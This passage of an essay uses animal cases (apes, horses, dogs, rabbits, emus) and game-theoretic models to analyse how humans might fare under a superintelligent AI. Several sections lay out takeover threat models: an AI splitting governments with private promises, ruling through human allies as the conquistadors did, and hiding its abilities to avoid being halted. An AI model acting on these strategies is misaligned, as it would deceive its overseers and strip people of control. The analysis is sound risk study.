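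These macaques have *bargaining power*, meaning they can give people a reason to make a deal by withholding something. This power covers only the object a monkey is holding. If the authorities decided to move the whole population elsewhere, the monkeys could not bargain over that decision.

### Capuchins with coins

Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos taught captive capuchin monkeys to exchange small aluminium discs for food (*How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, 2006). In each round, a monkey chose between two experimenters offering different things.

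Three monkeys first had 12 discs a session to spend on apple or another treat, at one disc per piece. The experimenters then halved the price of apple and cut the budget to 9 or 10 discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had bought before. All three bought more apple. One raised the share of its discs spent on apple from 47 to 69 per cent, and another from 42 to 64 per cent. The third kept spending about half its discs on apple, perhaps because it ignored the price.

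In later tests, five monkeys traded with two experimenters who might not hand over what they displayed. Both gave one or two pieces of apple with equal probability, but one displayed a single piece and sometimes added another, while the other displayed two and sometimes took one away. The monkeys made 71 per cent of their trades with the experimenter who displayed one piece. When both experimenters always gave one piece, whatever they had displayed, that share was 79 per cent.

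Chen and colleagues conclude that capuchins, like people, dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain. The monkeys could avoid a trader who delivered less than he displayed, but only because a second trader was available. The experimenters set the prices, and the monkeys could not influence them.

### What monkeys and apes can't negotiate

Monkeys and people traded on the spot and made no promises, both at the temple and in the laboratory. The temple staff can't make a deal with a macaque to leave visitors alone next week, and each trade gives it another reason to steal from someone.

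Trading is even harder for an animal when it has to give up food. Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008), in *Chimpanzee Autarky*, let ten chimpanzees exchange food with a person. The chimpanzees traded carrots for grapes 93 per cent of the time but apples for grapes only 2 per cent, even though they chose grapes over apples 79 per cent of the time when offered both. Four other chimpanzees, three of which had received language training since infancy, also turned down many trades for food they preferred.

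Brosnan and colleagues suggest that trading is worthwhile for a chimpanzee only when the gain is large, because its partner might take the food and give nothing back. Chimpanzees also have no firm rules of ownership. They respect what another animal is holding but not what it has put down, which makes it hard to store goods for trade. They almost never barter spontaneously among themselves.

But they do repay good and bad treatment. *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively* reports that apes responded in kind when a partner had repeatedly helped them get food or kept them from getting it. According to *Human and nonhuman norms*, chimpanzees also punish a thief that steals from them, but researchers have failed to get them to punish one that steals from another chimpanzee. Such punishment seems rare outside the laboratory too. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* cites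 a large observational study in which outsiders intervened in only 14 of 175 cases.

A cheated macaque therefore has nobody to appeal to, and it bargains alone. If all 333 macaques refused to return anything until the food improved, they might get better terms, but each would have to turn down food now for a shared gain later, and they have no way to agree to do that.

### The objection from foresight and coordination

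An important objection to the comparison with apes is that humans can plan ahead, bargain and coordinate. Gorillas couldn't foresee what the human lineage would become, let alone discuss what to do about it, whereas people are arguing about superintelligence before anyone has built it. They can agree on rules for developing AI and check whether others obey them. They can threaten to cut off an AI's electricity or chips, or promise it something in return for restraint. Billions of people can also act together through governments and companies. Most importantly, they can do these things before the AI becomes too strong for their threats to matter.

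The difference is relevant because large-scale cooperation helped make humans dominant, and an AI would face an opponent that already has it.

AIs might still coordinate better than people do. Copies of one system could share goals and exchange information very quickly, and two different systems might inspect each other's code before making a deal. But each would need to be sure that the other was running the code it had shown. Whether human coordination is good enough therefore depends partly on how well the AIs coordinate, and the case of the apes doesn't show how well they would.

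### The Hawk-Dove game

A weaker party can be safe from attack even if it would lose the fight. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price devised the Hawk-Dove game in 1973 to explain why animals competing for food or mates often back down instead of fighting to the death.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a version of the hawk-dove game in which two animals meet over a prize. Doves share it with other doves but give it up to hawks. When two hawks meet, they fight, and one takes the prize while the other is injured. Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury is worth −10. Each hawk has an even chance of winning the fight, so it gets (4 − 10)/2 = −3 on average.

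| Strategy | Average result against a hawk | Average result against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

Let *p* be the share of hawks in the population. A hawk's average payoff is −3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 − 7*p*, and a dove's is 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 2*p*. These are equal when *p* = 0.4. Hawks do worse than doves above that share, so their numbers fall, and better below it, so their numbers rise. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent hawks, or each animal is willing to fight 40 per cent of the time. A fight takes two hawks, so it happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent of meetings.

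When injury costs more than the prize is worth, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the cost of injury. If the prize is worth 4 and injury costs 20, 20 per cent of animals are hawks and 4 per cent of meetings end in a fight. If injury costs less than 4, being a hawk is always better and every meeting ends in a fight. *Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (2009) notes that doves are often more common than this theory predicts.

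*Serious Games* (2025) applies the game to humans and AI. It suggests that people could regulate or disconnect an AI that pursued its goals without restraint, so the two sides might settle into a balance between conflict and cooperation. But the animals in the game differ in almost nothing except aggressiveness, while a superintelligence and humanity might be very unequal.

To allow for that in the game, suppose the stronger party is certain to win any fight but loses *K* in the process, and the weaker party resists with probability *r*. The stronger party's expected payoff is then 4 − *rK* if it tries to take the prize and 0 if it doesn't. If *K* is 10, the weaker party is safe when it is more than 40 per cent likely to resist. If *K* is 5, it must be more than 80 per cent likely. If *K* is below 4, the stronger party gains by attacking even if resistance is certain.

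Making an attack more harmful to the stronger party can therefore protect the weaker one, provided the threat to resist is believable. It can be hard to make the threat believable, because a party that is sure to lose may be better off surrendering once attacked. Humans can make such threats more believable by forming alliances or arranging in advance for a response that nobody can easily call off. Trade also helps. If peaceful trade is worth 2 to the stronger party, *rK* has to exceed only 2 to make an attack unprofitable.

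### Three peaceful outcomes

A more general argument against catastrophe is that powerful parties with different goals usually settle into one of three fairly peaceful relationships. The first is mutualism, in which both benefit. In Ethiopia, for example, gelada monkeys let wolves hunt rodents among them, and the wolves leave the young geladas alone. The second is avoidance, in which each side is better off keeping away from the other, as swimmers and jellyfish mostly do. The third is indifference, which is how people treat most plankton.

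Supporters of this argument admit that some relationships end in disaster, but they think only a small share do. Greater ability would make it easier for an AI to destroy humanity, but also easier to cooperate with people or avoid them. Supporters therefore see no reason to expect disaster to be more common between AI and humans than between other pairs.

One weakness of the argument is that the total includes a huge number of species, such as plankton, that people seldom want anything from. If an AI wanted land and energy, the relevant cases would be the species that live where people want to farm or build, and many of those have fared badly. Supporters concede that a stronger party's indifference can be deadly when its projects get in the way of a weaker one.

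Greater ability also doesn't reduce the downsides of every option equally. A party that agrees to split a valley gives up half the land however advanced it is, and a more capable AI might find more uses for that half. But the effort and risk of taking it instead could fall almost to nothing.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) examines mutualism with a mathematical model. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they have enough leverage over it. People can have leverage because the AI needs their help or because they can damage it if negotiations fail.

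Suppose people need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before, and would keep working if they got it. If the AI could produce 70 per cent of its maximum output without human help, that help adds the other 30 per cent. If people could also destroy 10 per cent of its output in a conflict, their leverage is 40 per cent, so the AI would rather leave them a quarter than have no deal. If the AI later learned to produce 98 per cent without them and to limit the damage to 2 per cent, their leverage would fall to 4 per cent and no such deal would be possible.

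Economic growth could reduce the resources people need. In one version of the model, if AI made resources 20 times as productive for people, people would need only 5 per cent as much. But an AI that needed no help from people and expected no damage from them would still gain nothing by leaving them even that much. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will depend less on people, but some economists expect new kinds of human work to keep appearing.

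Even when people have enough leverage for a good deal, they may not get one. An AI with a very strong bargaining position would pay them only enough to keep them working, which could leave them worse off than if AI had never existed. Mohseni grants that people would lose nothing if the AI could get what it wanted without taking anything of theirs. Its indifference would then be peaceful, but whether that is possible depends on what the AI wants.

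### Why bargains fail

War is wasteful, so both sides can usually gain from a settlement. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* includes the suggestion that AIs would compromise with humans for this reason, as many social scientists would expect of rational, well-informed parties that can negotiate.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, asks when such a settlement would fail. Suppose an AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. If both sides think the AI has a 60 per cent chance of winning everything, the AI expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and humanity expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is then better for both than fighting.

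Now suppose that the AI puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent while humanity puts its own at 60 per cent. The AI will insist on at least 70 and humanity on at least 50, which adds up to 120, so they can't agree. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this before. Mohseni adds that an AI might hide its abilities if it expected people to halt it once they discovered them.

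A settlement can also fail if one side is getting stronger. In the first example, suppose that the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 60 to 90 per cent. Humanity would then expect nothing from war, so it might have to accept any small share the AI offered, and it could get 20 at most. Fighting now is worth 30 to humanity, which gives it a reason to fight before the AI gets stronger. The AI could promise to leave humanity 30 later, but humanity would have no way to enforce that promise.

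Human enemies sometimes limit a war by respecting borders or sparing each other's cities. Goldstein points out that an AI might have no territory or civilians, so humans and the AI could lack obvious rules to agree on. His proposals include limits on how fast AI can improve and a place for AIs in democratic institutions. He applies the model only to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger party loses almost nothing by fighting. He writes that the model does not apply to "humans who step on ant-hills".

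People might be able to hold an AI to an agreement by going to court, but only if somebody can enforce the ruling against it. Mohseni notes that once people had lost their leverage, the enforcer would have to be another AI or some constraint built into the first one. People would then depend on that AI or constraint working as they hoped.

### The Aztec and Inca empires

The strongest reply to this objection comes from human history. The rulers of the Aztec and Inca empires could plan ahead, make threats and form alliances, yet small groups of Spaniards brought both empires down. Daniel Kokotajlo uses these conquests as precedents for AI takeover in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

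Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He made allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, above all the Tlaxcalans, and took the Aztec emperor hostage. In the final assault on the capital in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. The Spaniards later broke the treaties they had signed with their allies and took control of them too.

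Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached the Inca empire in 1532. The Incas had just fought a civil war, and an epidemic had killed many of them. Pizarro promised that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor at their meeting and ruled through him for months. Some Inca generals later joined the Spaniards. Even so, the Spaniards did not gain full control until 1572.

In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, a reader argues that disease was the main cause. Native Americans had no immunity to smallpox, which by one account killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. The reader adds that Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African societies had no better technology than the Incas. Africans already had immunity to the diseases Europeans carried.

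Kokotajlo at first accepted that his lesson might apply only in times of chaos, but he withdrew that concession after reading three history books. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall view hasn't changed. His third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who captured important ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and without the help of an epidemic. But Afonso wanted ports, not whole empires, and he still failed to take Aden in 1513.

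The order of events suggests that disease mattered differently in the two empires. Cortés allied with Tlaxcala and captured the emperor in 1519, before smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, so disease can't explain those successes. But it killed the next emperor and many of the capital's defenders before the final siege. In Peru, the epidemic came before the conquest and helped start the civil war. The 168 Spaniards probably could not have taken the Inca empire at full strength.

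Kokotajlo also credits the Spaniards with superior diplomatic cunning, learned from earlier conquests. The evidence for this calls for some caution because, as Gardiner observes in *The Aztec Empire*, Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the people they conquered. Those writers were unlikely to stress how far the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés for their own purposes.

The Spaniards didn't always win. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had no single ruler to capture, killed two Spanish governors and drove settlers out of seven towns. In 1641 Spain recognized a frontier at the Biobío River. Both sides often broke the peace, but the Mapuche remained largely independent until the Chilean army occupied their land between 1861 and 1883. By then modern rifles had made conquest easier, and Chile wanted more farmland.

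These conquests show that the ability to bargain and form alliances doesn't guarantee a people's independence. They aren't evidence that intelligence brings dominance, because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they defeated. Unlike Cortés, who could live off local food and fight with weapons he had brought, an AI would at first depend on computers that people own and supply with power. People today also know what happened to the Aztecs and can warn one another around the world within seconds.

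The role of local allies carries over to AI better. An AI might not need an army of robots if it could help one group of people defeat another. Kokotajlo imagines a faction with AI advisers winning such a conflict, after which the advisers end up in charge. Until then, the AI would depend on its human allies, who could refuse to help if they realized the alliance was leading to AI control.

### Speech as a weakness

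Language lets people make treaties, but it also gives an AI a way to divide them. Nobody can persuade one gorilla to betray the others, because gorillas can't understand an offer. An AI could promise each government or company an advantage over its rivals and tell each something different in private.

People would find it hard to keep everyone from trading with an AI. If the AI needs chips from any one of 20 suppliers, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The AI would also have little reason to pay well. In Mohseni's model, competing suppliers bid the price down until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal.

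Suppliers could avoid this by forming a coalition that controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. A small coalition would be easier to hold together than one of all humanity, but its members would hold the bargaining power. Everyone else would depend on how that group treated them.

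## Horses and dogs: animals kept for use or company

People and an AI could bargain as long as each had something the other wanted. Horses were in a similar position for several thousand years. They couldn't negotiate, but people needed their work and fed them in return, until engines did the work for less. Most pet dogs do no work, and people feed them because they like having them around.

### The rise and fall of the American horse

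The American figures below come from Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*.

| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

The number of horses and mules on US farms fell by 88 per cent between 1915 and 1960. Other official counts differ slightly. Csorba (1959), an economist at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), gives almost 26 million in 1920 and under 3.4 million in 1958 in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*. USDA's *Livestock and Livestock Products* gives fewer than 3 million in 1959. According to *Less Horses*, a wartime newspaper item, the number of horses on farms began to fall in 1915, from 21.4 million, and the number of mules only after 1925, when it peaked at 5.9 million.

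The number of horses then recovered as Americans took up riding for pleasure. An industry survey put the total at 9.2 million in 2003. USEF's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever* breaks this down into 3.9 million horses for recreation, 2.7 million for showing, 0.8 million for racing and 1.8 million for other uses, including work. The American Horse Council's 2023 *Economic impact study* gives a lower total of 6.65 million, about a quarter of the 1915 peak.

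The size of the recovery is uncertain. USDA's *2022 Census of Agriculture* counted only 2.4 million horses and ponies, but it covers working farms and misses most animals in backyards and riding stables. The American Horse Council is a lobbying organization, and Kilby notes that larger numbers make the industry look more important.

When horse numbers recovered, most of the horses were also of a different kind from those that had pulled ploughs. Breeders registered about 2,000 Thoroughbred foals a year in the 1920s and more than 50,000 a year by the late 1980s, according to the American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024). Owners of plough horses stopped replacing them, and other people bred different horses for other purposes.

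### What happened to the surplus

Some of the unwanted horses and mules became dog and cat food. Csorba reports that federally inspected plants slaughtered about 19,000 for animal food in 1940, or 6 per cent of those "disappearing" from farms. In 1952 they slaughtered more than 357,000, and by 1956 the share had risen to 49 per cent. His yearly figures add up to about 3.4 million slaughtered from 1940 to 1958, while the number on farms fell by about 11 million.

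Those percentages overstate slaughter's share of deaths, unless uninspected plants killed a great many more animals. The number "disappearing" is the fall in the total from one year to the next, so it leaves out every animal that died and was replaced by a foal.

A herd can also shrink without anyone killing a horse. Suppose horses live for 20 years and their ages are evenly spread, so that a twentieth of the original herd dies each year. If farmers breed only half the foals needed to replace them, the herd halves in 20 years. That is close to what happened between 1920 and 1940, when Csorba's total fell by 44 per cent.

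Affection also kept some animals alive. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode say that many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, partly because they were attached to them. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* quotes them on this and calls it "somewhat reassuring". But these farmers seldom bred new horses.

### From Leontief to Andy Jones

The economist Wassily Leontief made the horse a standard example in debates about automation. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (Leontief, 1979) uses it to criticize a common measure of labour productivity, output divided by the number of workers. Suppose a district harvests 1,000 tonnes of grain a year with 100 horses, then buys tractors and keeps only 10 horses. With the same harvest, output per horse rises from 10 tonnes to 100, although the horses are no stronger and farmers want fewer of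 them. A rise in output per worker is therefore poor evidence that workers are becoming more valuable.

By 1982 Leontief was writing that computers were taking over first simple and then harder mental tasks, in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). He thought human labour might lose its place as the main factor of production. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he compared this to tractors replacing horses.

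American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but has generally been far lower since, so many economists came to treat his comparison as a failed prediction. But *Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that predictions of the horse's decline had failed repeatedly before one came true. A horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as on a road, so some observers expected canals to put horses out of work. Cheaper transport led people to send more goods, and total demand for horses held up.

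Railways seemed more threatening. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of daily coaches fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But railways also made horses more useful for carrying passengers and freight to and from stations, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine eventually replaced horses at nearly all their tasks.

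Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, makes this comparison in his essay *Horses* (2025). Engines improved steadily for two centuries, he writes, and for most of that time horses were unaffected. Once engines were good enough to replace them, horses soon disappeared. He thinks something similar is happening to his own work. He and his longer-serving colleagues used to answer thousands of technical questions a month from new staff. Within about six months of the company's AI being able to answer some of these questions, the number they received had fallen by about 80 per cent.

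Jones exaggerates the speed of the horse's decline. He says 90 per cent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but Kilby's figures show a fall of 60 per cent over those years. Olmstead and Rhode's *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) discusses how long horses and tractors were both in use. Even in 1940, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor. People might not have as long to adjust to AI. Manufacturers had to build each tractor and sell it to a farmer who could afford it, whereas a company can give an AI model to all its staff on the same day.

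### Comparative advantage and the cost of feed

Many economists think people will always have work because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as its lead is larger in some tasks than in others. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* tests this on a farm with one horse and one tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), while the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50.

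The tractor is better at both jobs. But each acre it ploughs costs the farmer 10 ton-miles of hauling, while an acre ploughed by the horse costs only 5. The horse therefore has a comparative advantage in ploughing. If the farmer has 3 acres to plough and can sell any hauling that is left over, the options are these:

| Who does what | Acres ploughed | Ton-miles left to sell |
|---|---|---|
| The tractor does everything | 3 | 20 |
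| The tractor ploughs and hauls, the horse hauls | 3 | 25 |
| The horse ploughs 1 acre, the tractor does the rest | 3 | 30 |

The best use of the horse adds 10 ton-miles of hauling a day. If hauling sells for 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer $1 a day. If it costs 60 cents a day to keep, the farmer is 40 cents a day better off with the horse.

Suppose that tractors become common and competition pushes the price of hauling down to 4 cents a ton-mile. The horse still has a comparative advantage in ploughing and still adds 10 ton-miles, but these are worth only 40 cents, so the farmer loses 20 cents a day by keeping it. Comparative advantage explains which job the horse should do if the farmer has it anyway, but does not guarantee that the job will pay for the horse's feed.

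One objection is that machines make feed cheaper too. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. The essay's writer suggests in the comments that other costs, such as stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time, didn't fall in the same way. AI might reduce people's living costs much more broadly than tractors reduced the cost of keeping a horse, since it could do the work of builders and doctors as well as farmers. But it could also raise the price of land and energy, which people need and AI systems would use.

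The writer therefore sketches a model in which people need equipment to be productive, and investors choose between equipping people and buying machines that work alone. Let *g* be the yearly growth in the productivity of people with equipment and *h* the growth in the productivity of machines alone. If a third of the income from human work goes to the equipment, wages grow each year by about

1.5*g* − 0.5*h*.

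In this model, wages avoid falling only if people with equipment improve at least a third as fast as machines. If people with equipment improve by 1.5 per cent a year and machines by 10 per cent, wages fall by 2.75 per cent a year and halve in about 25 years. Wages fall because investors can earn more by spending on machines, even though people don't get worse at anything. The model leaves out any new demand for specifically human work, so it shows only that wages could fall below the cost of living.

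### How workers differ from horses

Leontief thought people could avoid the horse's fate. In 1979 he wrote that "human beings are not horses", because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support family incomes, so that people would share the remaining work and the gains from machines.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study the economics of technology, revisited his comparison in an essay excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, adding that people can own capital and often prefer to deal with other people. A horse got none of the money its replacement earned, but someone who loses a job to AI could live off shares in the company that made it. That mainly helps people who already have savings, and the poorer half of American households own only about 2.5 per cent of the country's household wealth. Everyone else would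 need governments to redistribute income.

People can also learn new kinds of work, as farm workers' children did when they moved to factories and offices. A carthorse could switch from long journeys to short ones but could not learn office work. People lose this advantage if AI learns each new job as quickly as they do and then does it for less. They would still have the jobs that customers want a human to do, much as racing still requires a horse. Such jobs supported perhaps a quarter of the peak horse population.

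The wage argument applies to people as well as horses, but the fall in horse numbers is a poor guide to what would happen to people. Farmers decided how many foals to breed, so when demand for horses fell, births soon fell too. Employers don't decide how many children people have, and workers who lost their jobs would still be there, needing an income and able to protest.

### When property and votes protect people

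Property and votes depend on other people's behaviour. Shares are a claim that companies, banks and courts agree to honour, and an election changes a government only if officials and soldiers accept the result. If AI systems did most of the work of those institutions, people's legal rights would protect them only as long as the systems continued to respect those rights, which a misaligned AI might stop doing.

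Even obedient AI could weaken people's position. Governments have listened to ordinary people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and a general strike achieves little if machines can keep everything running. Norway is a hopeful precedent because it has earned enormous sums from oil since the 1970s and remained a democracy that spends much of the money on its citizens. But it had strong institutions before it found the oil, and Norwegians still staff them.

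A stronger party can also decide to keep a weaker one working. A commenter on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* jokes that, for a horse, "the Amish are an aligned superintelligence". Many Amish communities in North America could buy tractors but still plough with horses because their religious rules restrict machinery. Those rules protect the horses from being replaced by tractors, but the horses work hard for their keep and have no influence over the rules.

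### Dogs and wolves

Dogs descend from wolves and began living with people before farming started. Most genetic estimates put the split between dogs and wolves between 20,000 and 40,000 years ago, and one hypothesis is that domestication began in Siberia about 23,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about how domestication began. Hunters may have raised wolf pups, or less fearful wolves may have fed on scraps around camps and gradually become tamer.

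About 14,000 years ago, people at Bonn-Oberkassel in Germany buried a young dog with a man and a woman. Its teeth show signs of severe illness, probably distemper, and it is unlikely to have lived as long as it did without weeks of nursing. A sick puppy couldn't hunt or guard a camp, so someone may already have cared about it for its own sake.

Dogs have done far better than wolves, at least in numbers. The world has an estimated 700 million to one billion dogs and 200,000 to 250,000 wolves, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dogs for every wolf. People wiped wolves out across most of western Europe and nearly all of the United States outside Alaska, largely to protect livestock.

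Wolves have fared worse than dogs under human dominance, but not because they are less clever. In an experiment published in 2015, the animal psychologist Monique Udell gave ten wolves and twenty dogs a closed box of food. Eight of the wolves opened it within two minutes, but only one of the dogs did, and the dogs spent more time looking at the person nearby. In a world run by humans, getting help from a person is often more useful than being able to solve a problem alone.

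Perhaps three-quarters of dogs roam freely, though many have a household that feeds them. A much-repeated estimate is that 200 million dogs have no owner, but nobody has counted them. Manabi Paul and colleagues followed 364 free-ranging puppies in India and reported in 2016 that only 19 per cent survived to seven months, when they could start to breed. People caused 63 per cent of the deaths, for example by poisoning, beating or running over the puppies.

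Pet dogs are much safer, but their owners control nearly everything about their lives. People decide when they go out, whether they may breed and often when they die. American shelters killed about 330,000 dogs in 2024. Breeders have also shaped dogs to suit human taste, sometimes in ways that harm them. Bulldogs' flat faces make it hard for many of them to breathe. Their large heads make birth difficult, and in one British survey, vets delivered 86 per cent of bulldog litters by caesarean.

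Affection for dogs in general doesn't protect every dog. South Korea's parliament voted in January 2024 to ban the breeding and slaughter of dogs for meat from February 2027. At the time, the country had millions of pet dogs and nearly half a million dogs on meat farms.

### Humans as pets

The idea that machines might keep people as pets is at least half a century old. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that if computers took control, humans would survive only if the computers allowed it and might, with luck, become their pets. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, told *Omni* magazine in 1987 that he imagined a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans" and that he was rooting for the machines.

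In 2015 Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, wondered whether people would be gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. He later said that being a pet might be quite pleasant, and that he had started feeding his dog steak because he wanted to treat it as he hoped to be treated. Also in 2015, Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky.

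Minsky and Musk are both right to mention luck. Gorillas benefit from the human tendency to care for helpless young, and dogs benefit even more, because thousands of years of selection have made them good at appealing to it. For instance, dogs have a well-developed muscle, mostly lacking in wolves, that raises the inner eyebrow and makes their eyes look larger and sadder. An AI might have no such tendency for people to appeal to.

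If an AI did become fond of people, its affection could protect them better than their usefulness. A farmer who values a horse for its pulling power has a reason to replace it when something pulls better, but someone who loves a particular dog doesn't usually exchange it for a cleverer one. Kilby notes that pets tend to stay with the same people for life, while horses, which people keep for sport and sale as well as company, pass through a series of owners. But an AI might be fond of human company in general rather than of particular people, and it could then breed more agreeable humans or build companions it preferred.

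### The survival of a kind and the lives of its members

Forecasts that humans will survive leave open most questions about how many will live and how well. Horses were never close to extinction, even after their numbers had fallen by nearly nine-tenths. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them, and farmers kill most of those raised for meat within a couple of months. Animals in a growing population can therefore have shorter and more miserable lives than those in a shrinking one, which may consist of old horses in comfortable retirement.

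An animal can also be well cared for without being free. A well-kept dog eats better than a wolf, gets medical treatment and usually lives longer, but the wolf chooses where to go and can find its own mate. Some people might accept a life like the dog's if the machines treated them kindly enough. They would have to decide before giving up control, however, because a human pet, like a dog, would have no way to overrule its owner's decisions.

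## Rats, mosquitoes and microbes: less intelligent life that thrives or does harm

Greater intelligence does not always bring control over other species. People decide how many horses and dogs to breed, but rats live in cities without anyone having planned it. Rats, mosquitoes and bacteria are less intelligent than gorillas but harder for humans to control. These species flourish, and some of them kill people in large numbers.

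The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a similar argument against fears of superintelligence in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He pointed out that less intelligent creatures, such as a flock of emus, can defeat even groups of people with modern technology.

### Deaths and costs

Malaria, which is caused by a parasite that mosquitoes carry, killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's news release *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). Of those people, 95 per cent died in the organization's African region, and most were children under five. There were about 282 million cases, 9 million more than the year before.

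Bacteria that have evolved resistance to antibiotics kill even more people. In *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024) estimated that 1.14 million people who died in 2021 would have lived if drugs had still worked against their infections. They estimated that 4.71 million would have lived if they had never caught those resistant infections.

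Other species mainly do economic harm. IPBES, an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, estimated that invasive species cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019. People had brought all these species to new regions, often on purpose.

### The emu cull of 1932

In 1932 about 20,000 emus moved into the wheat country around Campion in Western Australia, where many of the farmers were former soldiers. The birds ate and trampled the crops and broke fences, which let rabbits in. The farmers asked the defence minister for machine guns, and he sent Major G. P. W. Meredith with two soldiers, two Lewis guns and 10,000 rounds of ammunition.

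The soldiers began shooting on 2 November, but the emus scattered and ran out of range. Two days later the soldiers ambushed about 1,000 birds near a dam, but their gun jammed after they had killed a dozen. Meredith then had a gun mounted on a truck, which couldn't keep up with the emus and shook too much for anyone to aim. The army withdrew after about a week, having killed somewhere between 50 and a few hundred birds.

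A second attempt lasted until 10 December. Meredith claimed 986 kills with 9,860 rounds, or exactly ten per bird, which suggests that at least one of the figures was not a careful count. Even if he was right, the soldiers had killed only about 5 per cent of the flock.

Cegłowski describes Australia's emu cull as fought by motorized army units with machine guns on fast pickup trucks, and jokes that the country has never recovered from its defeat. The real operation involved three soldiers and a badly chosen weapon. The state had more success when it paid people to shoot emus, and in 1934 hunters claimed 57,034 bounties in six months. Settlers had also wiped out the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island in the nineteenth century without the army. The cull is good evidence that intelligent animals such as humans can choose a poor method, but not that humans were unable to control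 emus.

### Australia's war on rabbits

Rabbits are a better counterexample, because Australians have fought them for well over a century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen on his estate in Victoria for hunting. Within fifty years their descendants had spread across most of the southern half of the continent.

In 1887 New South Wales offered £25,000 for an effective new way to get rid of rabbits. Louis Pasteur sent his nephew to Australia with a plan to infect them with chicken cholera. The judges rejected it, partly because the disease did not spread well from rabbit to rabbit, and nobody won the prize. Western Australia later built more than 3,000 kilometres of fence, but rabbits got past the line before the fence was finished.

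In 1950 Australian government scientists released the myxoma virus, which killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within two years the rabbit population fell from perhaps 600 million to 100 million. But milder strains soon replaced the deadliest ones, which killed rabbits so quickly that mosquitoes had little time to pick up the virus and pass it on. The rabbits also evolved resistance. At one lake in New South Wales, a strain that had killed about 90 per cent of infected rabbits killed only about 25 per cent seven years later. A second virus killed most rabbits in the driest regions after 1995, but the survivors again became more resistant. Australia still has roughly 200 million rabbits, which cost its farmers about A$200 million a year.

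However, Australians have removed every rabbit from Macquarie Island, which covers 128 square kilometres in the Southern Ocean. Between 2007 and 2014 they used a virus, poisoned bait and trained dogs, and also got rid of the rats and mice. The project cost about A$25 million, or nearly A$200,000 per square kilometre. At that price, clearing the 5 million square kilometres where rabbits live on the mainland would cost about A$1 trillion, or 5,000 times the damage rabbits do to farms each year. It would also spread poison among livestock and native animals. These are good reasons not to try, whether or not it would work.

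### Smallpox, rinderpest and the screwworm

Humans have deliberately eradicated two infectious diseases. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. From 1967, WHO teams traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Rinderpest, a viral disease that killed most of the cattle in parts of Africa in the 1890s, was declared eradicated in 2011.

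Both viruses were unusually good targets for eradication. Smallpox infected only people and produced an obvious rash, and one vaccination gave years of protection. Malaria parasites can stay in the blood without causing symptoms, and no vaccine protects against them nearly as well.

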